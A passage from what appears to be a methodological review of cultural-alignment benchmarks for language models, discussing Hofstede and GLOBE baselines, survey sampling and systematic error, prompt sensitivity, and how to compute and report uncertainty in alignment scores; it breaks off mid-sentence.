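Uncertainty avoidance did much better in *A replication of Hofstede's uncertainty avoidance dimension across nationally representative samples*, which Minkov and Hofstede published in 2014. They built a new index from the 2010 European Social Survey, and it correlated at 0.81 with the original scores across 17 countries. FORRT's *Culture and Organizations*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records this as a success and lists no other attempt. But with only 17 countries, the 95% confidence interval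 runs from about 0.54 to 0.93, and the survey covered only Europe and Israel.

Minkov and Anneli Kaasa later found neither uncertainty avoidance nor masculinity in nationally representative data from over 50,000 people in 47 countries (*A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach*, 2020). They chose questions about work goals and stress at work so that defenders of the model could not blame a failure on questions about society in general, as they could with earlier tests. The European result could still be right about Europe, if uncertainty avoidance separates, say, Scandinavia from the Mediterranean but means little elsewhere.

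Minkov also analysed a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. Individualism was robust when he measured it with better questions, and power distance looked like one aspect of it instead of a separate dimension. He now prefers a reworked version of long-term orientation, which he calls flexibility versus monumentalism. Indulgence can still serve as a summary of the WVS answers it came from, though researchers could just use those answers directly.

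Individualism is the best supported of the six dimensions, so it is the safest to use as a baseline. But the VSM 2013 individualism questions are not a safe way to measure it in a model, because they hardly correlated with each other in 57 countries.

### Is GLOBE a better baseline?

GLOBE, an international study of leadership whose main results came out in 2004, is a common alternative to Hofstede's scores. Some of its nine dimensions overlap with his. In *LLM-GLOBE*, Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark on GLOBE's framework, which they described as rigorous and empirically validated. GLOBE's data come from 17,370 people in 62 societies, or about 280 per society.

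GLOBE's respondents were all middle managers in food processing, finance or telecommunications. They didn't all work for one employer, as Hofstede's IBM respondents did, but they were hardly more typical of their countries. The managers rated their society both as it was and as they thought it should be. On most dimensions, countries that scored high on one rating tended to score low on the other. In more hierarchical societies, for example, managers tended to want less hierarchy. A model could therefore look close to a country on one set of scores and far from it on the other.

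### From nations to people, and to models

National dimensions describe how countries' average answers correlate, which can be quite different from how individuals' answers correlate. Suppose that 30% of people in country A answer yes to question X and 30% to question Y, while in country B both figures are 70%. Suppose also that within each country, a person's answer to X doesn't help predict their answer to Y. The correlation between X and Y is then 1 across the national averages, 0 within each country, and only 0.16 among all the individuals together, so it would be wrong to conclude that X and Y measure a personal trait.

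The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from data about groups. In *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), McSweeney argues that users of Hofstede's work commit it routinely. Hofstede's model wasn't meant for individuals, and a country's high individualism score is a poor guide to whether a particular employee there is an individualist.

It is unclear whether to treat a language model's answers as those of a person or of a country. If a model answers the VSM once, its answers are like one person's, but the index applies only to group averages. Answers from 50 runs can be averaged, but they vary because of randomness in the model's output rather than differences between people. If the answers don't vary at all, the index can change only in large jumps. A one-step change in the answer to the question about being consulted changes power distance by 35 points,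 about the gap between Germany (35) and Brazil (69).

Hofstede also insisted on comparing matched groups, which are similar in everything measurable except nationality. In his 2013 article, he criticised two researchers who had given the VSM to 329 Arab students at a university in Sharjah and were surprised that the results differed from the Arab scores in his books. He wrote that they were comparing "apples with oranges", because students and IBM employees differ in much more than nationality. Surveys of new groups usually reproduce the differences between countries but not the scores themselves. A chatbot is surely a worse match for Arab IBM employees than Arab students are.

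Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) dealt with part of this problem in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*. They told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to answer as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, and compared only how the three nationalities ranked. Only the nationality changed, while the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same, which is close to matching. They averaged five runs of each model, with different random seeds, in place of a group of respondents. GPT-3.5's five runs in its default configuration would have been nearly identical, because a setting called top-p was 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely next word.

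With only three places to rank, success on this test is hard to distinguish from luck. Masoud and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the order is right and −1 when it is reversed. If a model ordered the three places at random on each of the six dimensions, its average tau would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.26. GPT-4's average was 0.11, which is what one might expect from guessing. Llama 2's was −0.73, clearly worse than guessing.

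They also concluded that GPT-4 represented China better than the United States, because it ranked China correctly on four of the six dimensions and the United States on none. Random ordering would rank a given country correctly on four or more dimensions about 10% of the time, and on none about 9% of the time. Masoud and colleagues describe their baseline as the findings of the 2013 VSM, but the published scores come mainly from older data, and the Arab scores for four of the dimensions come from the small IBM samples.

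Karinshak and colleagues compared four Chinese models with four American ones. One of the Chinese models, Qwen-14b, was probably far smaller than GPT-4, so a difference between the groups could reflect size or training methods as much as culture. The benchmark also has other language models judge open-ended answers, whereas GLOBE's managers ticked points on a scale. The judged scores may be useful for comparing models with each other, but they are not directly comparable to the human results.

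More recent papers are not always more careful. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, trained a model on WVS answers from each of eight countries and compared the results with Hofstede scores, which they called "human ground truth". One country was Iraq, whose IBM sample Hofstede had considered too small to report separately. Asseri and Asseri's matched Saudi and American characters are closer to what the VSM manual asks for, but there are only 12 per country, well short of 50 respondents.

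Some uses of Hofstede's framework don't depend on the country scores. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used everyday dilemmas based on his six dimensions to train models to favour one side, such as individualism over collectivism. The models became worse at taking the opposite side when told to. The experiment requires only pairs of answers that express opposing values, so errors in the national scores wouldn't affect it.

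### Are surveys the wrong test of culture?

Branco, Silva and colleagues (April 2026) argue in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* that comparing models with survey results is a mistake however good the survey is. They want to know whether a model can handle what a group regards as its own culture, which they think often has little to do with the social categories in surveys. Portuguese people love fado music, for instance, whatever their level of education. They also object that scoring a model against survey answers implies that it can fit at most one culture.

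The second objection applies to a model's default answers but not to its answers for a named country, because one model can describe both Portuguese and Jordanian opinion if the prompt specifies which. The first objection is stronger. A survey about God, divorce and democracy leaves out songs, jokes, food and history, so a model could match the share of Portuguese respondents who gave each answer and still seem foreign to Portuguese users.

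As an alternative, Branco and colleagues had nine Portuguese-speaking students write questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer, such as who the first king was. The questions don't mention Portugal, so the model has to guess the country. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% of the 327 questions right, and 78% when told to assume a Portuguese context. Many of its errors evidently came from guessing the wrong country, and a survey comparison that names the country wouldn't detect them.

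A large model adapted to Portuguese scored 40% on the new test, while the general model it was built on scored 26%. On questions adapted from BLEnD, an existing benchmark of everyday cultural knowledge, the same two models scored 52% and 50%. The smaller versions of the two models differed by only 1.5 percentage points, or five questions, on the new test. Scores on the new test are low partly because the question writers were told to prefer questions that ChatGPT and similar models get wrong.

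More importantly, the new test measures knowledge, while surveys measure opinions. A model can know when Portugal became a republic and still badly misjudge how many Portuguese people think divorce is acceptable. Using a model to predict public opinion, or checking whether it favours one country's moral views, requires data on what people there think, and surveys are the main source. The test also has a sampling problem of its own. Undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, and nobody can calculate how far their idea of Portuguese culture differs from a retired farmer's. A national survey would at least try to interview both.

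## How much of an alignment score's error comes from the survey?

With a national sample of about a thousand people, random sampling error usually accounts for very little of the distance between a model and a country. Changing the prompt can affect that distance much more. Systematic survey errors could matter a lot, but alignment studies have hardly measured them. The effect of survey error also depends on whether a researcher is comparing two models or two countries.

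### Two models scored against one country

Survey error can change the order of two models even when both face the same baseline, because it cancels only partly. Suppose that the true share of people who would answer yes is t, the survey result is t + e, and the two models answer q₁ and q₂. The difference between their squared distances from the survey result is

(q₁ − t − e)² − (q₂ − t − e)² = (q₁ − t)² − (q₂ − t)² − 2(q₁ − q₂)e

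The e² terms cancel, but the last term remains unless the two models give the same answer.

For example, if the true figure is 54% and the survey result is 56%, a model that answers 60% is closer to the survey result than one that answers 50%, but the second model is closer to the truth, missing it by 4 points instead of 6. The first model's squared error minus the second's is 36 − 16 = 20 when measured against the truth and 16 − 36 = −20 when measured against the survey. This change of −40 is the last term in the formula, −2 × 10 × 2.

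A survey error of 2 points is ordinary, since the standard error for an evenly split question is 1.7 points with an effective sample of 830. The models swap ranks only if the midpoint between their answers, here 55%, lies between the true figure and the survey result. Sampling error would cause this in about 28% of surveys if the true figure were 54%, but in only about 0.2% if it were 50%.

Benchmarks average over many questions, and random errors then largely cancel in the comparison between models. If two models differ by 10 points on each of 100 questions, sampling error typically shifts the difference between their average squared distances by only about 3.4 squared points. Two models that miss by 20 and 21 points differ by 41 squared points, so their order is fairly safe. (This treats the errors on different questions as independent. They aren't entirely, because the same people answer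 all of them.)

Survey errors that run in the same direction don't average out across questions. Suppose respondents understate their tolerance by 5 points on every question. If one model overestimates true tolerance by 5 points and another underestimates it by 5, they are equally accurate. But compared with the survey, the first appears to be 10 points off and the second appears perfect, and adding more questions doesn't correct this. Rankings are therefore most vulnerable when one model is consistently more liberal than the other and the survey has a liberal or conservative bias.

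### One model scored against two countries

Comparing countries offers less protection, because each national survey has its own errors. If the random error in a survey result s has a variance of σ², the expected squared distance of a model's answer q is

E(q − s)² = (q − t)² + σ²

The extra σ² is larger in countries with fewer or more tightly clustered interviews. A model that matched two countries' populations exactly would therefore seem to fit the one with the smaller effective sample less well. On a question with four equally common answers, its expected total variation distance from the survey results would be 0.020 with an effective sample of 1,200 and 0.049 with an effective sample of 200.

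The effect is much smaller for a model that makes large mistakes. If it misses the true figure by 20 points in both countries, sampling error raises the typical miss (the square root of the expected squared distance) to 20.1 points in the first country and 20.3 in the second. So if a model's measured error is several points larger in one country, differences in sample size are unlikely to explain it.

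Systematic survey errors can produce a gap of that size, and they can make a model look either better or worse aligned than it is. Suppose that 40% of people in each of two countries distrust their government, and a model answers 30% for both. If the first country's survey is accurate, the model misses by 10 points there. If poor sampling raises the second country's result to 50%, the model appears to miss by 20. But if people in the second country are afraid to admit their distrust and the result is 30%, the model appears to have no error there.

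Subtracting one country's result from the other's removes any error that both surveys share. Errors specific to each country remain, and if they are independent, their variances add.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) corrected its results for sampling noise, so we can see how much difference the correction makes with real data. It used the 2023–24 survey whose ratings of crying and flirting came up earlier. The survey placed 15 behaviours in ten situations each, giving 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party. In 90 societies, 25,422 people rated how appropriate some of these were, from −2.5 to +2.5.

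The local teams used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students. The number of ratings behind a society's average for one scenario had a median of 54 and ranged down to one.

Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give each scenario, asking each model five times for each combination. For each scenario, they calculated the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey averages, which shows whether the estimates reflect where the behaviour is more acceptable. They also calculated the spread ratio, which is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by that of the survey averages. It shows whether the estimates differ between societies as much as the survey averages do.

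The noise was measured by splitting each society's respondents into two halves and correlating the halves' averages across societies. The ceiling calculated from this, which is the correlation a perfect model would reach, averaged 0.90. About a fifth of the variance between the societies' averages was therefore sampling noise. By the earlier reliability formula, a ceiling of 0.90 with 54 ratings per society means that about 7% of the variation between individual ratings lies between societies. With 1,000 ratings per society, the ceiling would be above 0.99.

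The table shows the correlations before and after correction. Eriksson and colleagues corrected them for noise in the survey and in the models' repeated answers together. The column for survey noise alone is an approximation, the original correlation divided by 0.90.

| Model | Correlation | Survey noise removed | Both kinds removed | Spread ratio | Survey noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
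| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Correcting for survey noise changes little, even with a fifth of the variance due to noise. The models still identify the pattern of differences only weakly and estimate the differences at about half their real size. For GPT-5.4, noise in the model's answers lowered the correlation more than noise in the survey did.

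A software fault caused a larger error than either. In the first analysis of GPT-5, the program had stored a rating for only 15.6% of the model's replies, which gave a correlation of 0.21 and a spread ratio of 0.58. With all the replies, the correlation is 0.27 and the spread ratio is 0.49.

The split-half method can't detect errors that affect both halves equally, such as bias from the large share of students. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this bias in the 54 societies with enough student respondents. Averages for students alone correlated at 0.98 with those for the full samples, and GPT-5's estimates for people in general correlated at 0.28 with both. Its estimates for university students were noticeably different, but their correlation with the students' averages was still only 0.30.

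This is good evidence that the models didn't do badly just because the prompt named the wrong population, but weaker evidence that students' norms resemble everyone else's. Most respondents were students, so the two sets of averages were bound to be similar. If farmers and pensioners in some societies have quite different norms from students, neither set would show it.

Comparing the samples with representative surveys gives some idea of how large that problem could be. The participants also answered questions about values, and their national averages correlated with those from the merged World Values Survey and European Values Study data at 0.73 for freedom of choice, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. The samples evidently capture much, but not all, of the variation between societies.

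A pessimistic assumption is that the samples' averages for everyday norms have a correlation of only 0.73 with the true national averages. If so, and if the samples' errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes, a perfect model of the national populations would reach 0.73 instead of 0.90. Dividing by 0.73 to correct for this raises GPT-5's correlation from 0.27 to 0.37 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.33 to 0.45, which are both still poor.

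The models' results also varied greatly by behaviour. GPT-5's average correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.07 for talking. Poor samples alone are unlikely to explain this, because the same samples supplied the ratings for all three. Societies disagree more about some behaviours, which gives a model more variation to predict, and this explains part of the difference. After allowing for this, the models still did better on behaviours that people considered vulgar.

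### Are models really worse on poorer countries?

All four models made larger errors in less developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues first removed each society's average difference between model and survey, and then correlated the remaining error with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Societies with a lower index also had somewhat noisier survey data (a correlation of −0.25), so noise might have been the cause. Adjusting for it made almost no difference:

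| Model | Correlation of error with development | Adjusted for sampling noise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.52 | −0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.66 | −0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.77 | −0.76 |

Sampling noise therefore does not explain why the models look worse on poorer societies, and a lack of knowledge about these societies may not explain it either. Most of the link between development and error disappeared after adjustment for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its average ratings varied across scenarios. The variation in ratings had the stronger relationship with error for all four models, by a wide margin for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In less developed societies, the average ratings for acceptable and unacceptable behaviour tended to be closer together, but the models overestimated the gap nearly everywhere.

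People in those societies may really see less difference between the scenarios, but careless answering would produce the same pattern. If a fifth of the respondents ticked boxes at random, their answers would average about 0, so a true average of +2 would shrink to +1.6 and one of −2 to −1.6. A model that gave the true averages would then appear to be off by 0.4 points on both. Comparing two halves of the respondents wouldn't reveal the problem, because the averages in both halves would shrink by the same amount.

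Translation is another possible cause of error. But Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, so the difference between their results can't come from different translations. None of the four models reproduced that difference, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

### Some results contain much more noise than others

A survey that is precise for one purpose can be nearly useless for another. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, had GPT-4.1 predict the answers to 22 new questions in a survey of the Baltimore area. They registered the predictions before the 1,161 residents answered, so the model can't have memorised the results.

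They ranked the questions in several ways, such as by average answer or by the gap between conservatives and liberals, and checked how well the model's ranking matched the survey's. To estimate the noise, they also split the respondents into random halves and compared the halves' rankings.

| Questions ranked by | Agreement between halves | Approximate ceiling | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
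| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| City–county gap | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Black–white gap | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Gap between full-time employed and unemployed | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Conservative–liberal gap | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The agreement between halves, which Bafna and colleagues treat as the ceiling, is too low a ceiling for a model compared with the full sample, because each half has only half the respondents and both halves contain errors. If r is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the full sample is 2r/(1 + r), and the ceiling is its square root. The third column shows this ceiling, which is approximate because the formula is meant for ordinary correlations, not rank correlations.

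On the employment gap, GPT-4.1 appears to have no room for improvement if the benchmark is 0.55, but plenty if it is 0.84. The model's ranking agreed with a random half of the sample at 0.51, almost as well as the other half did, so its prediction was about as useful as a new survey of 580 people. On the conservative–liberal gap, noise explains only part of the poor result.

The contrast between the first and last rows also applies to cross-national benchmarks. A survey that measures Jordanian opinion well enough may be much too small to show how Jordan's young graduates differ from its older ones. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that the margins around their alignment distances narrowed steadily as the number of respondents in each demographic group rose. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) deals with this by redrawing each group's respondents at random and reporting the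 resulting distance as a lower bound next to the models' scores.

Pooling reduces sampling error. Wightman and colleagues averaged their alignment scores over all 50,116 European respondents and dozens of questions, and resampling the respondents gave margins below ±0.005. The models' scores ranged from 0.607 for GPT-5.5 to 0.746 for Claude Opus 4.7. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, but pooling doesn't remove systematic error.

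Survey weights also seem to matter little, at least for overall results. When Chen and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet with WVS respondents, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence only varied between 0.0371 and 0.0373 depending on whether they weighted the survey answers. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics used for weighting, such as age and sex, barely affect the score. The comparison doesn't test the effect of imbalances that the weights don't correct, such as too few politically disaffected people.

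### How much the model's answers move

Rewording a prompt doesn't change the human baseline, so any change in the score must come from the model's answers. Several studies have reworded prompts to show how unstable the scores are.

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) gave 143 WVS questions to four small models. The score was the average squared distance between a model's answers and a country's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, the United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, while Germany and Iran are 0.069 apart.

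When the model Mistral reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers at random, Mistral's distance from the United States was 0.022, about the same as between some Western countries. When it reasoned but always chose the most likely next word, the distance was 0.188, nearly three times the distance between Germany and Iran. Sampling error in a survey of 830 people adds only about 0.0001 to such a distance, if individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 on this scale.

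Systematic survey error would matter more, especially in comparisons between similar countries. If the American and British surveys each had independent errors of about 5 points on every question, those errors alone would put the two countries 0.005 apart, more than half the distance Libovický reports. A claim that a model is closer to Britain than to the United States therefore needs better evidence than a claim that it is closer to Britain than to Iran.

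Libovický also found that the squared distance stabilizes only after about 100 sampled answers, whereas many earlier studies used between one and ten. The choice of formula added further uncertainty, because the squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of answer shares, had a correlation of only 0.47 across models and set-ups.

The order of the answer options can matter too. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries' human results. Sampling error in a national average would be only about 0.01 on this scale.

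In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries. The model seemed to value some nationalities more than others when it had no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" every time when it had one. People's survey answers also shift, though less completely, when researchers add or remove a "Don't know" option.

Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. The models' answers were 1.9 to 6.1 times as far from the human results as the countries were from each other, depending on the prompt. Part of this distance is probably unavoidable because GlobalOpinionQA contains only national results. Most variation lies within countries, so a real French person's answers would also be far from the French average.

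*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) used the ten questions behind the cultural map. GPT-4o, answering in English as a Bangladeshi man, matched the survey answer on 80% of them, but on only 40% when the order of the options was reversed. With ten questions, that drop is a difference of only four questions.

Scoring answers as right or wrong can also magnify survey error. Suppose the most common answer counts as correct, and 41% of a population would choose one answer and 40% another. In a survey of 830 people, the second answer would come out ahead about 37% of the time. A sampling error of one or two percentage points could then lower a model's score on a ten-question test by 10 percentage points.

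### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad examined the same ten questions more systematically. They put each question to 12 models with ten random seeds, and then with 30 system prompts that combined three tones with ten descriptions of the respondent. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(standard deviation across seeds + standard deviation across prompts) / standard deviation between models' average answers

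The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question, and the median across all 117 was 0.87. Three other pairs were excluded because the model refused to answer. GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six of the ten questions, and GPT-4o-mini's on only two.

This ratio compares noise with the spread between models, not between countries, so it doesn't show that noise drowns out the differences between cultures. Suppose that models' average answers to some question have a standard deviation of 0.7, national averages have one of 2, and the noise is 0.8. The ratio is 1.14, so researchers would struggle to tell one model from another, but the noise is still less than half the spread between countries. To get an upper bound, Nguyen and Ahmad also added the two kinds of noise directly, which gives a larger ratio than the usual method of adding their variances.

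Their figures for the map itself are easier to interpret. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, but Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. By comparison, Tao and colleagues found that naming Jordan in the prompt reduced GPT-4o's distance from that country from 4.10 units to 0.36.

Sampling error in a country's position is much smaller than the larger of these shifts. The map's formulas multiply respondents' scores on the two axes by 1.81 and 1.61. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 before this scaling, the average of 830 respondents has a standard error of about 0.06 units on each axis. That is still much larger than the 0.01 by which Finland, the closest country to GPT-4o, was closer than Andorra.

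The choice of countries also affects the result. Tao and colleagues mapped 107 countries and territories, but Nguyen and Ahmad used only 88 because they required complete data on all ten questions, which several European countries lacked. Many models are placed near European countries, so removing some of those countries can change a model's nearest neighbour even if its position stays the same.

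GPT-4o's position on the map also differs between studies. Nguyen and Ahmad put it 0.45 units from the reference position they took from Tao and colleagues, and regard this as a successful replication. That is fair for the broad finding that models cluster on the self-expression side of the map, but the difference is too large to support claims about individual countries, because it is more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland in the original study.

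### Which errors have researchers measured?

Zerhoudi compared the random error from the survey with that from the models. The median standard error was 1.6 percentage points for the survey results and 2.5 for the average of the six models' repeated answers, so the survey contributed about 30% of the combined random variance. Both standard errors are small compared with the models' average error of 19.9 points.

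They still matter for deciding whether a particular estimate is good enough. Zerhoudi allowed an error of up to 10 points. The evidence clearly put 20% of the estimated differences between two countries inside that limit and 32% outside it, and was inconclusive for the other 48%. More answers from the models would settle some of the inconclusive cases at little cost, but the rest would require more interviews.

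The next table shows how much of a 20-point gap between a model's answer and the survey result could come from survey errors of different sizes, assuming the survey's error is unrelated to the model's. Under that assumption, the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the gap, so a 5-point survey error accounts for 25 of the 400 squared points.

| Survey error | Size | Share of the squared miss |
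|---|---|---|
| Sampling error with 830 respondents | 1.7 points | 0.7% |
| A moderate systematic error | 5 points | 6% |
| Half the gap between two surveys of the same Arab country | 8 points | 16% |
| Eight years of change in Greek attitudes to homosexual neighbours | 14 points | 49% |

The last two rows come from particular regions and questions, so they are not typical of the whole world. But the survey's share of the error grows as models improve. If a model misses the truth by only 5 points and the survey does too, half of the squared distance between them comes from the survey.

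The survey's share of the error is also larger for differences between countries. Zerhoudi's average error for these differences was 16.6 points. If the two surveys have independent errors of 5 points each, together they contribute 50 squared points, or about 18% of the total squared error instead of 6%. Studying differences helps remove mistakes that a model makes in every country, but it makes the quality of each national survey more important.

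The assumption that the two errors are unrelated may also be wrong. The WVS results are public, and Wightman and colleagues consider it highly likely that current models have memorised some of them. In the example at the start, a model that had memorised the published figure of 56% would get a perfect score although the true figure was 54%. The model's answer would contain the same error as the survey, so the distance between them would not show it. This is a good reason to test models on surveys whose results have not yet been published, as Bafna and colleagues did.

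Researchers have measured how sampling error affects alignment scores, and for national samples the effect is mostly small. They have also measured the effects of prompts, answer order and repeated sampling, which are often large. Eriksson and colleagues tested one possible source of bias, the large share of students interviewed, but only within samples made up mostly of students.

None of these studies measured how much refusals, missing regions, mistranslation, caution or invented interviews change a model's score. Larger samples or better prompts wouldn't reveal these effects. Scoring the same model answers against two independent surveys of one country, such as the two German surveys of 2017–2018, would show how much the score depends on who ran the survey. It would still miss any error that both surveys share.

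## How should the error be calculated and reported?

Papers that compare models with survey respondents differ widely in what they report about the human data. Researchers can calculate most of the random error from the published survey files, but they have to handle systematic errors separately.

### What four recent papers report

In *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026) told five models to answer the cultural map's ten questions as members of 234 occupations, such as accountants and nurses. The table compares their reporting with that of three other 2026 papers. Four papers are too few to show how common any of these practices is.

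| Paper | Survey and dates | Weights | Respondents | Margin for the human results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czolgowski and Iyasele | WVS wave 7, 2017–2022 | none mentioned | about 3,000 in China, 2,500 in the US, 1,200 in Slovakia | yes |
| Eren and colleagues | Integrated Values Surveys, dates only in the reference list | none mentioned | not given | no |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | WVS, 2017–2022 | yes | not given | no |
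| Wightman and colleagues | European Social Survey, 2023–24 | no population-size weights | 50,116 in 30 countries | yes |

The ellipses in Eren and colleagues' charts show how far apart the countries in each region are. They look like margins of error, but they would stay about the same size if every country had a million respondents.

Wedgwood and colleagues weighted the human answers properly, but some of their comparisons use only part of a national sample. Their Canadian baseline, for example, consists of people who did the interview in French. They don't report the number of these people in the paper, so readers can't tell how precise that baseline is.

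Czolgowski and Iyasele showed the effect of sample size most fully. They redrew the human answers 1,000 times for each demographic group, and the 95% interval for a model's distance was about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300. But they kept each model's 100 answers fixed because they considered these an experimental quantity, not a sample from something larger. The models' answers were partly random, so another 100 would have given a slightly different distance.

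### Describing the human data

A paper should say whose answers the baseline represents. "Adults living in private households in Jordan" is more informative than "Jordanian culture". It should also mention any substitute populations. Czolgowski and Iyasele wanted to compare a Polish model with Poles, but Poland isn't in wave 7, so they used Slovak respondents and said so. Their only question asks how important God is in the respondent's life, and readers can judge whether Slovaks are a fair stand-in on that subject.

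The dates reported should be those of the fieldwork in each country, since wave 7 began in some countries years before others. The version of the data file should be reported too. Czolgowski and Iyasele count 93,728 respondents in wave 7, while Zhang and colleagues count about 95,000. The difference could come from different releases, different cleaning or rounding, and a version number would help show which.

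"Weighted" can mean several things. Lyberg, Pennell and colleagues (2021), in *AAPOR/WAPOR Task Force Report on Quality in Comparative Surveys*, which they wrote for the American and World Associations for Public Opinion Research, list three kinds of weights:

- design weights, which correct for unequal chances of selection
- adjustment weights, which correct for people the survey missed or who refused, and make the sample match known population figures
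- population-size weights, which make large countries count for more in an international result

A comparison with one country needs only the first two. Wightman and colleagues left out population-size weights so that respondents from large countries wouldn't dominate their results. This is a reasonable choice, but it means their averages describe the survey's respondents, not the population of Europe.

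Papers should also list the questions that are missing, whether because a national team didn't ask them or because a model didn't answer. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, asking models to predict how someone from a given country would answer brought Gemini 2.5 Flash closer to the survey by 0.075 and GPT-5.4 by 0.073. But Gemini gave usable answers to only 79.0% of the questions and GPT-5.4 to 96.7%. If the questions Gemini skipped were harder than average, GPT-5.4 may have done better on the ones both models answered.

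In a November review, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, Hou and Wang (2026) make similar recommendations for research on simulated respondents. They advise reporting the population, weighting and precision of every human benchmark, and giving people and models the same questionnaire. They also point out that unweighted answers from people who answered every question describe only those people, unless researchers justify a wider claim with a statistical model.

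Some of this information has to come from the survey organisations. According to Lyberg and colleagues, organisations that run comparative surveys often tell users little about quality problems, so the published margins of error are too small. They recommend releasing a full account of the methods with the data. They add that some researchers know about the problems but don't report them.

### Resampling people, prompts and runs

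The easiest way to calculate the random error in a score is the bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the study by drawing new samples from the data already collected:

1. Draw neighbourhoods from the survey at random until there are as many as in the original sample. The same neighbourhood can come up more than once. Keep all the interviews in each, with all their answers.
2. Draw prompts at random in the same way, and then draw runs from each prompt.
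3. Calculate the weighted answer shares and score every model against this one new sample.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate interval.

If the survey team drew neighbourhoods separately within each region, the resampling should do the same. It should also keep each person's answers together, because an unusually religious person will affect the results on many questions at once.

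When the data file doesn't identify neighbourhoods, researchers can resample individual respondents and multiply the resulting margin of error by the square root of an assumed design effect. A design effect of 1.45, the figure given earlier, would widen the survey part of the margin by about 20%.

Even a bootstrap of whole neighbourhoods can leave out the effect of interviewers. Lyberg and colleagues explain that interviewers influence answers through their behaviour and personal characteristics, and that normal margins of error don't include this. Suppose each interviewer conducts 40 interviews, and answers given to the same interviewer have a correlation of 0.02. The design effect from interviewers alone is 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78, which reduces 1,200 interviews to an effective sample of about 670. If the data file identifies interviewers, and each worked in separate neighbourhoods, researchers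 can resample interviewers with all their interviews. They can separate interviewer effects from neighbourhood effects only if the survey used at least two interviewers in each area.

For the models, it is usually better to use more prompts than more runs. Hou and Wang derive a formula for repeated answers from the same simulated person, and it applies equally to repeated answers to the same prompt. With K prompts and r runs of each, the variance of the average answer is

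(A + B/r) / K

where A is the variance between prompts and B the variance between runs of one prompt. Suppose that rewording the prompt shifts the share of "yes" answers by a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, and that the model says yes about half the time.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 3.5 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.8 points |
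| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.6 points |

Twenty prompts with 25 runs each give a more precise result than five prompts with 1,000 runs each, and require a tenth as many runs in total. Researchers who make a claim about only one prompt can keep that prompt fixed and resample the runs, as long as they say so.

Bootstrap intervals are too high when a model is very close to the survey. The original sample differs from the population by chance, and each resample adds a second random difference of the same typical size. For a model that matches the population exactly and an effective sample of 830, the measured total variation distance on a question with four equally common answers averages 0.024, but the resampled distances average about √2 times as much, or 0.034. The 95% interval can then lie mostly or entirely above the measured score. This hardly matters for a model that is 0.20 away. For scores near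 the noise floor, reporting the floor next to the score is safer than relying on the interval.

### Differences and ranks

Scoring every model against the same resample matters most for comparisons. If a resample happens to contain unusually many religious people, it will tend to move the distances of similar models in the same direction, and much of the change cancels in the difference between them. Suppose two models' scores each have a standard error of 0.010 and a correlation of 0.8 across resamples. The standard error of the difference is then

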